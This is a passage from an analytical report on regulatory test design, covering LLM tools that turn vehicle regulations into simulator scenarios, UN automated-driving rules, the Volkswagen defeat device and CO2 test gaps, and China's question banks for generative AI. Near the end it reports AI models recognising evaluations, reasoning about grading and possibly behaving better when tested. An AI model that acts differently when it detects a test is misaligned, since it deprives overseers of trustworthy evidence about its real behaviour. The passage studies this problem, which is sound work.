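RegulaRAG outputs English prose, but a simulator needs code. The *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025) distinguishes three levels of scenario detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as a car approaching a stationary one. A logical scenario adds ranges, such as speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. A concrete scenario is the most detailed, and is the kind a simulator runs. RegulaRAG gives specific values for the speed and load but omits the road, the lighting and many other details that a simulator needs.

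Zolfaghari and colleagues suggest passing their output to another language model that writes the code. They point to work by Lebioda and colleagues, some of whom are in the same Munich group, who showed in 2025 that language models can turn requirements from vehicle regulations into configuration code for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

*Chat2Scenic* (2026) presents a system that turns descriptions from American and UN vehicle regulations and other sources into scripts in a specialised scenario language. Users can refine the results in a chat. On a set of 123 scenarios, 76.4 per cent of the system's scripts compiled, meaning that the software accepted them as valid code, compared with 30.1 and 16.3 per cent for two earlier methods. A script that compiles may still describe the wrong situation. On a stricter measure, which the researchers call framework accuracy, the system scored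 58.2 per cent, against about 11 per cent for the other two.

When a script doesn't compile, an engineer can see the failure and fix it or try again. Scripts that run without errors but test the wrong thing are more dangerous. For example, if the extraction step supplies a wrong speed, the code will use it.

TARGET, a system by Deng and colleagues, uses GPT-4 to translate each traffic rule into a small formal language and builds test scenarios from the result. It produced 284 scenarios from 54 rules, and these revealed 610 failures in automated driving systems, including broken traffic rules and collisions. The method could be useful under R157, which requires a car to obey local traffic rules but doesn't list them.

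The 610 failures show that TARGET is good at finding faults, which is easier than testing compliance. A collision is a fault even if the scenario that led to it was based on a misreading of the rule. But in type approval, a test based on a misread rule could fail a car that obeys the law or pass one that breaks it.

### What the regulation leaves unsaid

Experienced testers also rely on knowledge that no regulation states, such as which details a test needs and which terms mean the same thing. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (Xue, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes RAFT, a system designed to obtain this tacit knowledge from language models. RAFT prompts three models (GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1) to list the basic concepts in a field and keeps those that at least two of them list. It then collects every model's suggestions for how to write rules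 in a formal "if–then" language and for what makes a rule testable.

RAFT's last part is the most useful for the law. It checks whether a rule is complete, whether its terms are definite, whether a tester can carry out the action and observe the result, and whether the rule conflicts with another. For example, one stock exchange rule allows a certain type of bond order only in the "Core Bond Trading Session". RAFT classes it as untestable because the rule does not include the session's times. By the same standard, R152's ban on "unreasonably" switching the control strategy would also be untestable.

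In a trial on 19 financial documents, RAFT classified 77.6 per cent of requirements as suitable for automatic testing. The finished test cases had an average F1 score of 91.7 per cent in finance, 92.7 per cent in the automotive field and 87.2 per cent in the power industry. The researchers report that generating and reviewing the financial tests took 2.5 hours, against 5.7 hours or two weeks for other methods.

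One of their examples shows how a rule can change when it is translated into a formal version. Under a New York Stock Exchange rule, a trade counts as a "block" if it involves at least 10,000 shares or stock with a market value of at least $200,000. The formal version replaces the second condition with "Price = $200,000 or more". A sale of 5,000 shares at $50 each is worth $250,000, so it qualifies under the rule, but it does not qualify under the formal version unless "price" means the value of the whole trade.

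Three models may share a misreading because they have learned from much of the same text, so asking all three does not remove this risk. Their agreement also has no legal standing. A system that fills gaps with tacit knowledge bypasses the consultation that the 1958 Agreement requires for significant interpretations, and may not mark where it has done so.

### Using extracted tests in an approval

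Zolfaghari and colleagues measured how well the output matched their own list, and they do not report that any approval authority has used the output. R152 would not prevent the use of such a list for planning. It specifies the tests and makes the technical service responsible for them, but the test procedure does not specify who must write the plan. If a generated plan left out the test at 42 km/h, the technical service would still have to run that test.

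Extracted scenarios could also be run in simulation as part of an approval. In September 2024, the working party GRVA resumed discussing a French proposal to allow virtual testing under R152 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Emergency Braking System*, 2024). Supplement 4 to the current series, which took effect in September 2025, builds on that proposal (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 02 series of amendments*), so R152 appears to accept some simulated tests.

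## UN Regulation No. 185 and the move from fixed tests to safety cases

UN Regulation No. 185 (R185), which WP.29 adopted in June 2026 for automated driving systems (ADS) in general, leaves most of the choice of tests to the manufacturer. A program that can extract a test plan from R152's tables could therefore extract much less from R185. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and the monitoring of cars in service "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

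R185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless enough parties object during the six-month period that began on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

At the same session, WP.29 adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26), under a separate 1998 treaty. That treaty does not provide for mutual recognition, and its parties include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party should start to bring all or part of the text into national law or tell WP.29 why it cannot. The American follow-up has so far been voluntary. In July 2026, NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on updating its guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and safety management, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

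### Why the drafters did not list the tests

R157 could express its cut-in duty as a formula because it covers one kind of system on one kind of road. R185 applies to cars, buses, trucks and light four-wheeled vehicles, on motorways and other roads. A manufacturer may seek approval for a driverless taxi in a city centre or a truck that runs between two depots. The cut-in formula is of little use for the taxi, whose hardest case may be a cyclist who looks over her shoulder and might turn left. Engineers can use mechanics to calculate the taxi's stopping distance, but not to decide how likely the turn has to be before the taxi should brake.

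A regulation can cover a very large number of cases without testing each one. If a traffic situation has ten parameters with five possible values each, there are about 9.8 million combinations, and testing them all at one minute per run would take nearly 19 years. R157 avoided this by setting limits that hold for any combination and letting the authority pick a few to test. To do the same in R185, the drafters would have needed such limits for every manoeuvre of every kind of vehicle on every kind of road.

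Balcombe (2020), in *Certification of AVs*, a set of slides for the International Telecommunication Union, argued that defining track tests in a regulation for every combination of system and operating conditions "is not feasible and would require continuous updating". The history of R157 supports this, since its drafters more than doubled the speed limit without revising the cut-in formula. Balcombe proposed simulating scenarios instead, drawn from crash data, risk analysis, developers' experience and systematic variation of the parameters. Balcombe argued that with "sufficient coverage" one could expect the system to react effectively, but somebody has to decide how much coverage is sufficient.

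### The EU's intermediate step

The EU had already taken a middle course between fixed tests and safety cases in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), its rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules cover only three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two hubs, and parking a car in a prepared car park. With so few uses, the European Commission could still set parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios. For everything else, the manufacturer has to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

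The regulation distinguishes between nominal scenarios (ordinary traffic), critical scenarios (such as low sun dazzling a camera), and failures of the system or the vehicle. It measures unreasonable risk against a manually driven vehicle "in comparable transportation services and situations" but, unlike R157, does not specify that the driver is competent and careful.

The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria, meaning the level of risk at which it considers the system safe enough. A footnote gives the example of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. No authority could check this figure by driving, because showing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or nearly three and a half years of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night.

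The choice of unit also matters. The same hourly target allows a shuttle that averages 20 km/h five deaths per billion kilometres, but allows a truck that averages 80 km/h only 1.25. A manufacturer of slow vehicles would therefore prefer a target per hour, and a manufacturer of fast ones would prefer a target per kilometre.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, accepts fatality rates measured per hour, per kilometre or per trip. The manufacturer also selects the comparable service, and need not use accident data from services that are not truly comparable. The guide describes the EU's rules as a "complete and unambiguous legislative framework", but it contains more than eighty pages of voluntary advice on how to interpret them.

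### What the manufacturer must supply

R185 and GTR 26 extend this approach to automated driving in general. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for GTR 26, requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system, a safety case, arrangements for monitoring its vehicles after sale, and results from simulation, track and road tests. The safety case links the other items and consists of claims about the system, arguments for why they are true, and evidence for the arguments.

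A small part of a safety case for a city shuttle might look like this:

- **Claim.** At 30 km/h, the shuttle does not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van at least 12 metres ahead.
- **Argument.** The system reacts within half a second and then brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 4.2 metres before braking and 6.9 metres while braking, 11.1 metres in all.
- **Evidence.** Track measurements confirm the delay and the braking, and simulations vary the light, the road surface and the pedestrian's clothing.

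An assessor can repeat the arithmetic, but has more reason to ask why the manufacturer assumed 12 metres. A pedestrian could also step out 8 metres ahead, and the shuttle could stop in that distance only if it passed parked vans at about 24 km/h or less. R157's drafters decided which pedestrians a slow-moving car must avoid, whereas under R185 the manufacturer proposes which ones and has to defend the choice.

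According to UNECE's correction to the draft guidance, the manufacturer must also explain how it selected scenarios to cover the situations that the system can reasonably be expected to encounter. An annex to R185 gives some help, with a table of road users' behaviour that covers pedestrians, cyclists and animals. In May 2026 the non-profit Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user", which would have brought them under every duty that uses the term. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the working party GRVA left the question for later, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

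The manufacturer then has to show, with metrics and targets, that its tests cover these situations reasonably well. In a proposal for the official guidance, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission lists four ways to judge coverage: by the operating environment, the skills the system needs, the types of scenario, and the rules of the road. The Commission warns in a footnote that none of them is enough alone.

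Suppose a taxi has to perform 20 manoeuvres in six kinds of weather, which makes 120 combinations. Twenty tests are enough to include every manoeuvre and every kind of weather at least once, so the manufacturer could report full coverage of both after testing only a sixth of the combinations. A left turn across a cycle lane, for example, might have been tested only in sunshine.

R185 does not specify how many scenarios are enough either. In another proposal, the European Commission encourages the manufacturer to explain its choice of scenarios and justify the total for tests of the fall-back response, which takes over when the system can no longer drive normally. The Commission also removed earlier references to statistical methods for setting the sample size. Scenarios differ too much between systems for one number to suit them all, but without a statistical method an assessor has less basis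 for questioning a manufacturer's number that looks low.

Most of the scenarios will run only in simulation, so the manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible. Engineers usually distinguish verification, which checks whether the software computes its model correctly, from validation, which checks whether the model matches a real vehicle. If the simulated shuttle stops in 11 metres on a wet road and the real one needs 13, the software may be free of errors and still unfit for the purpose. Ciuffo and colleagues devote about thirty pages of their guide to such checks.

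After sale, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports to the authority. Deaths are too rare to give an early warning, so the Commission has examined indicators that might reveal danger sooner. It applied several to 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of everyday driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on this measure than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision, the basis of the cut-in formula, scored 0.832. Because normal driving is so much more common than crashing, either indicator would still produce many false alarms.

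### What the assessor checks

The approval authority or its technical service audits the safety management system, examines the safety case and runs a limited set of confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's evidence. R185 doesn't fix the speeds and gaps for these tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to explain the relevant paragraph, lets the assessor derive them from the system's description, its operational design domain and the claims in the safety case. The assessor may run the tests inside the domain, at its edge or outside it, and could check, for instance, whether a taxi approved for dry weather detects that it has started to snow.

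The same proposal allows confirmatory tests in simulation, which R157 does not accept in place of track and road tests. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, an error in the simulator could affect both the original result and the check on that result. The assessor can still use track and road tests, and has good reason to insist on them if the simulator is in doubt.

In *ADS* (2026), the engineering association SAE proposed further powers for the assessor. The assessor could name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests "under agreed upon protocols". It could also vary the manufacturer's scenarios, as long as the variations are reasonable and the simulator can run them. These powers would help with gaps in coverage, but the manufacturer would learn of each missing case before testing it.

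A short series of confirmatory tests can miss serious gaps in a safety case. If the system fails in 2 per cent of the scenarios that the safety case claims to cover, twenty randomly chosen tests have about a one-in-three chance of revealing at least one failure, and a hundred have an 87 per cent chance. A good assessor will do better than random selection by looking for weak points in the safety case's argument, which requires understanding how such systems fail.

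The text of R185 still has gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain submitted a list of mismatches in September 2026 between the requirements in sections 6 and 7 and the assessment provisions in section 8. Some requirements have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. Britain asked whether to keep section 8 as it is, align it, simplify it or remove it. Removing it would be surprising, because the treaty governing UN Regulations requires each one to include the methods for demonstrating performance.

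Compared with R157, most of the six test questions have moved towards the manufacturer:

| Question | R157 | R185 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the test examine? | Functions that the regulation lists | The claims in the manufacturer's safety case, which must meet general requirements |
| In which conditions? | The regulation describes the situations, and the authority sets speeds and gaps | The manufacturer selects scenarios, and the assessor may choose others |
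| What does it measure? | Collisions, distances and detection range | Metrics that the manufacturer selects and justifies |
| Which value passes? | Numerical limits for many functions | At least the safety of a competent and careful driver, which the manufacturer has to translate into targets |
| How many runs? | Minimum road hours, with track repetitions left to the authority | A number that the manufacturer justifies |
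| Who chooses and judges? | The authority | The manufacturer chooses first, and the authority judges |

### The guidance and interpretation document

GRVA's workshops have drafted a guidance and interpretation document to keep authorities from reading these open terms differently. According to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), it is a table that sets the regulatory text beside an explanation and examples. A working version from UNECE emphasises that the document adds no requirements and that the regulations remain the only authoritative texts.

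The entry on the "competent and careful human driver" shows how much discretion the explanations can leave manufacturers. R157 turned this phrase into two computer models, which give different results for ordinary cut-ins. A proposal from July 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats the driver as a general concept instead. Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept and allow for national differences. They may simulate a reference driver, compare the system's behaviour with that of real drivers, or combine the two, and the guidance does not presume that any approach is better. A manufacturer could therefore choose R157's late-braking model and argue for it, though an assessor who knows how that model performed against real near-crashes would have grounds to object.

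Other proposals from July would make the guidance easier to check but less demanding. The draft said that one clause on safety management ensures a company has "effective communication channels", while the proposed wording refers only to the existence of such channels. Another proposal would remove the expectation that companies actively develop staff competence through structured training, and refer instead to whether they have training plans and keep them up to date. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a plan exists, but judging whether it works may take months and be disputed.

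The workshops dealt with nearly 60 change requests at their July meeting in Brussels. In September, GRVA asked the secretariat to send the revised document to WP.29 for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to the session report in UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the document for WP.29's November session. R185 is due to take effect about two months before the document could be adopted at the earliest, so the first applicants may have only a draft to work from.

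Some countries had wanted the guidance sooner, while others feared that changing the schedule would disrupt their national consultations. GRVA has also set up a workshop where authorities and industry can compare how they apply the new rules. It first met in October 2026 and is due to run until November 2028.

### Whether the exchange is worth it

The main advantage of R185 is that it can cover systems its drafters had not thought of. A manufacturer with an unusual vehicle can build a safety case for it without waiting years for an amendment. R185 also makes it harder to design a system just to pass the tests, because there is no fixed list to prepare for. That benefit depends on how independent the assessor is. If most confirmatory tests come from the manufacturer's own scenarios, the manufacturer can prepare for them as it would for a fixed list.

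Governments and industry both welcomed the result. UNECE argued that common rules would prevent "fragmented national approaches", as UN News reported, and the car makers' association OICA praised the texts for bridging two treaties and two systems of certification. The Netherlands would go further. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, it proposed an "AI management system" for vehicles that would regulate AI through a company's processes, without AI test procedures for particular products or new approvals when a model changes. Without the review of updates that R157 requires, an update could make a car brake later, and the authority might learn of it only from the monitoring data.

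China accepted the common framework but wanted more of the detail in law. Its representative welcomed the drafts in January 2026 but said that more work was needed and that China was basing its own regulation on the GTR draft "with additional and more detailed provisions". China published the resulting mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on the same day that the UN sent out R185, and it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

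Japan raised a problem that directly affects the safety case. Some new systems are "end-to-end", meaning a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. The argument about the shuttle treats reaction and braking as separate steps, each with its own evidence. Engineers can still time an end-to-end system from the outside, but may not be able to establish why it reacted or whether it would react the same way to a slightly different pedestrian. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan's paper mentions poor visibility into decisions, results that are hard to reproduce, and difficulty finding the causes of accidents. Japan proposes identifying these problems first and considering specific requirements later.

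Differences between assessors are the most serious weakness because of mutual recognition. If one authority accepts a weak safety case, the others have to accept the approval, although they can still act against vehicles that prove not to comply. When Switzerland asked whether the powers that one paragraph of R185 gives approval authorities extend to those receiving a foreign approval, the British representative replied that they apply only to the authority granting it. Under R157, receiving authorities could at least repeat a cut-in test and compare the result with the formula. With a safety case, two competent assessors may disagree about whether the argument was good enough without either having misread the regulation.

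Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, said the rules should be treated as the beginning of a developing framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). His description is fair, since nobody has yet approved a vehicle under the regulation.

The drafters had no formula for city driving, so a safety case is an improvement over having no common rule. For motorway cut-ins, R157 already has a formula, though a lenient one. A pending proposal would exempt lane keeping systems from R157 once they have an R185 approval, replacing that formula with whatever standard the manufacturer can defend in its safety case. R185 could instead have kept the formula as a minimum for motorway systems and used the safety case for the rest.

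## Emissions approval and the Volkswagen case

The drawback of fixing a formula in advance is that manufacturers can design for the test instead of the road. Regulators learned how far this can go from exhaust emissions testing, where testers have almost no room to interpret the rules.

Until 2017, new car types in the EU went through the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a laboratory test in which the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a prescribed pattern of speeds. For nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, the rules answered all six test questions:

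| Question | What the rules supplied |
|---|---|
| What does the test examine? | A car that represents its type |
| In which conditions? | A set speed for every second of a 20-minute, 11 km cycle, at 20 to 30°C |
| What does it measure? | Milligrams of NOx per kilometre |
| Which value passes? | 80 mg/km for a diesel car under the Euro 6 standard |
| How many runs? | One if the result is at most 70 per cent of the limit, otherwise up to three |
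| Who chooses and judges? | The technical service, with almost nothing left to choose |

Two competent laboratories should get similar results from such a test, which cannot be expected of two assessors reading a safety case. But everyone knew the driving cycle in advance, and it was gentle. The car took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h and drove at 120 km/h only briefly. An engineer could work out which engine speeds and loads the test would cover, keep emissions low at those, and neglect the rest.

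### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

American regulators use a different test cycle, which is just as public. Manufacturers in the United States certify the safety of their own cars but need approval for emissions. Every vehicle sold in the country needs a certificate from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by the California Air Resources Board (CARB).

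Equipment that removes NOx from diesel exhaust uses extra fuel or a urea solution that somebody has to refill. A manufacturer can therefore save its customers money and trouble by running the equipment less.

A laboratory test also differs from road driving in ways that a car's ordinary sensors can register. For instance, the car follows a known sequence of speeds and never turns a corner. Volkswagen's software used such signals to detect when a test was under way, then turned the emission controls fully on, but the controls did much less the rest of the time. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company admitted the cars had a second calibration, a separate group of engine settings intended only for certification tests.

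### What the road measurements found

Researchers discovered the fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet strict NOx limits, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. It commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars sold in America, where the limits were stricter.

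The team ran its tests in spring 2013. It fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on set routes in California, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* The team also drove one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and tested two of the cars in a laboratory.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, from another manufacturer, generally stayed within the standard.

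The measurements could show that something was wrong but not why, because only three cars were tested and a broken part or a steep hill can also raise emissions. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but the repaired cars still emitted too much. On 3 September 2015, the company admitted to using a defeat device, but only after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

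The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015. The allegations covered about 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States since 2008. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts NOx emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard.

### Deception and lawful preparation

High emissions on the road do not by themselves prove fraud. In October 2014, the ICCT (2014) published measurements of 15 diesel cars over 97 trips totaling more than 6,400 km. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the Euro 6 limit for NOx. Some of the excess arose because engineers had designed the cars for a mild test, without writing any software to detect it.

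The law prohibits defeat devices. The American definition covers design features that make emission controls less effective in conditions one can reasonably expect in normal use, with exceptions such as features that protect the engine from damage. Under this definition, a manufacturer may tune a gearbox to the speeds of the test cycle but may not switch off the NOx controls outside the laboratory.

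Between these cases, European manufacturers used "thermal windows", software that reduced exhaust cleaning in cold or hot weather. One Volkswagen version cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33°C, although much of Europe is colder than that for much of the year. In July 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such software can be a defeat device. It also ruled that protecting the engine does not justify the software if it would be active for most of the year. The test procedure, however exact, could not have settled whether such software was legal.

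Carbon dioxide (CO₂) testing shows lawful preparation more clearly. The EU sets each manufacturer a target for the average official CO₂ value of its new cars, and a manufacturer that misses it pays €95 per car for each gram per kilometre over the target. On a million cars, lowering the average by one gram per kilometre can therefore save €95 million. Manufacturers could lower the official value by fitting low-resistance tyres or charging the battery before the test, without much difference to the fuel that owners burned.

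Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) report in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* that under the old cycle, cars registered in 2001 emitted on average 4 per cent more CO₂ on the road than in the official test, and cars registered in 2016 about 37 per cent more. Drivers' habits are unlikely to have changed enough to explain this increase, so most of it probably came from manufacturers getting better at the test.

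### The repairs

A European working group was already preparing on-road tests before the scandal, and its members supplied most of the European data for the ICCT's 2014 study. The resulting procedure, called Real Driving Emissions, became binding for new types in September 2017. A tester attaches portable instruments to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes in town, on country roads and on the motorway. The on-road limit for NOx is the laboratory limit multiplied by a conformity factor:

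| New types from | Conformity factor | On-road limit for a Euro 6 diesel car |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

Portable instruments are less exact than laboratory ones, which justifies some allowance. The first factor allowed far more than this imprecision justified, and gave manufacturers time to adapt. A manufacturer can't prepare for one exact trip, just as it can't prepare for the exact parameters of R157's track tests, which are undisclosed. But the procedure still sets bounds on temperature, altitude and driving style, and a car may emit more outside them.

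For CO₂, the EU replaced the laboratory cycle with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which took effect for new types in September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later. It lasts 30 minutes instead of 20, covers twice the distance and reaches 131 km/h. There is no on-road limit for CO₂, although an ICCT researcher called for one in 2017, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). Since 2021, new combustion cars and plug-in hybrids have had to carry meters that record fuel consumption, and the European Commission uses the data to monitor the gap between official and real values.

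The EU also changed who checks the approvals. Since September 2020, Regulation (EU) 2018/858 has let the Commission review how national authorities grant approvals, test cars on the market, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, and a fifth of these tests must cover emissions. A country with 2.8 million new registrations a year must therefore run 70 tests, including 14 for emissions. Fourteen is few for a market with hundreds of models, so much depends on whether the authority picks the suspicious ones.

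### How well the new CO₂ test worked

The ICCT expected the WLTP to cut the CO₂ gap roughly in half. At first it did better. Díaz and colleagues compared official values with fuel logs that German drivers keep on a website, and with on-board data from about 8 million cars across the EU:

| Registered in | Official test | Gap in drivers' logs | Gap in on-board data | Plug-in hybrids, on-board data |
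|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEDC | 30% | | |
| 2018 | WLTP | 8% | | |
| 2021 | WLTP | about 11% | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | WLTP | 11–12% | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | WLTP | 12% | 19% | 401% |

The two sources probably differ because the website attracts private owners, while the on-board data include company cars, which tend to have larger gaps. The jump from 8 to 18 per cent is therefore mostly due to the change of source, and the fair comparison is between 8 and 12 per cent in the logs.

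Even that growth is slower than it once looked. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) had estimated the gap for 2022 at 14.1 per cent, but from data on only about 2,700 cars from that year. In the newer analysis, the gap measured from the logs appears to have stopped growing in 2024.

The official emissions value for a plug-in hybrid depends on a "utility factor", the share of driving that the formula assumes to be electric. Suppose a car emits 150 g/km on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the formula assumes 80 per cent electric driving, the official value is 30 g/km. If the owner does only 30 per cent of their driving on the battery, the car emits 105 g/km, three and a half times as much. The laboratory may have measured everything correctly, but it cannot test how much of an owner's driving will be electric.

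The EU has begun to correct the factor. Transport & Environment (2025), a campaign group, describes a first correction for newly registered models in 2025 and existing ones in 2026, and a second due in 2027 or 2028. newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026) reports a draft proposal to suspend further corrections. The on-board data end with cars registered in 2023, so they cannot yet show whether the first correction worked.

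The remaining gap matters for the climate. Between 2018 and 2023, the average official CO₂ value of new cars fell by 28 per cent, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15 per cent. Excluding electric cars, the official value fell by 16 per cent and real emissions by an estimated 1 per cent. These figures don't cover NOx, so they are not evidence for or against the on-road NOx limit.

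### AI models that recognise tests

Some AI models can also tell a test from ordinary use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Nolan (2025) reported in *'I think you're testing me'* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the technical report published with the model in November 2026, describes more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra already showed many. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of awareness in 41.1 per cent of its samples when the model reasoned at length, Forkast reports.

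That percentage affects what a good score means. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test tasks without misbehaving. If it acts the same way in use, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate on similar tasks is below 0.3 per cent. If it recognised 411 of the tasks as tests and behaves better when it recognises a test, only the other 589 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the bound rises to 0.5 per cent.

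The tasks that a model recognises as tests are probably not a random selection. A staged opportunity to do serious harm is easier to recognise than a routine coding job, so the tasks that stop being informative may be the ones an assessor most needs. For example, OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in a set of hard hacking problems, and GPT-6 Astra never tried to use it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the model reasoned about how it would be graded in about half of the cases. That count excludes any awareness the model did not put into words.

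A model that mentions being tested has not necessarily changed its behaviour as a result. It may also suspect a test just as often in ordinary use, in which case the suspicion makes little difference to the score. To find out, a tester needs comparable data from ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

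### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers at Volkswagen wrote the defeat device, so investigators could ask who had ordered it and regulators could demand its removal. A model can develop evaluation awareness without anyone programming it in, in which case there may be no culprit and no piece of code to delete. This can happen because developers train models by grading them on huge numbers of artificial tasks, and a model that learns how the grading works may score better.

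A legal definition based on effects would still be useful. The American rule on defeat devices depends on whether emissions controls work less well in normal use, which a regulator can establish without proving a motive. A rule for AI could likewise forbid a material difference between behaviour in tests and in use, whatever caused it. The regulator would then need some equivalent of the on-road test to detect that difference.

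On-road testing works for NOx because every trip with the engine running produces some, and an instrument can measure it. A car that stays clean on any route an inspector might choose has to be clean on most roads. The AI behaviour that most worries evaluators is rare, and may depend on opportunities that months of ordinary use never provide. No instrument can measure it either, so somebody has to decide what counts as misbehaviour.

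Developers can make tests more like real use. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the work that OpenAI staff give to Codex, the company's coding agent. This gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. But testers still have to stage dangerous opportunities to see what the model would do with them, because offering real ones would be reckless.

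## China's test question banks for generative AI

Chinese rules for chatbots and image generators also use staged situations, in this case lists of sensitive questions. A model passes if at least 90 per cent of its answers are acceptable. This is the closest AI law has come to the numeric tests used for vehicles.

### From a duty to a percentage

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), imposes five duties on providers but sets no numerical threshold for any of them. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and fair competition,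 respect other people's rights, and make their output more accurate and reliable.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice covers most public chatbots. It refers only to "relevant state provisions" for how to conduct the assessment.

The national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, set out the assessment method in a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* describes it as a supporting document for the interim measures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It says that providers that file should follow the document's assessment chapter and submit the report.

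Most of the document then went into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. As with the cut-in formula in R157, the companies that have to pass the test helped to write it. CSET's full translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek among the drafters, alongside universities and state bodies such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

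The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. The 90 per cent rule is worded as a requirement in the main text, but the list of risks and the test method are in appendices that the Chinese original, the Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), labels as informative. A provider could therefore argue for a different method, but it would have to make that argument to the regulator that decides on its filing.

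### The questions and the pass marks

The standard breaks the five duties of Article 4 into 31 risks. For each risk, the provider needs a minimum number of test questions:

| Duty in Article 4 | Risks listed | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| No discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Intellectual property and fair competition | 5 | 20 | 100 |
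| Rights of others | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The whole bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, so the provider decides which risks the other 870 or more cover. The bank must include every language and type of content the service offers, and the provider must update it at least once a month.

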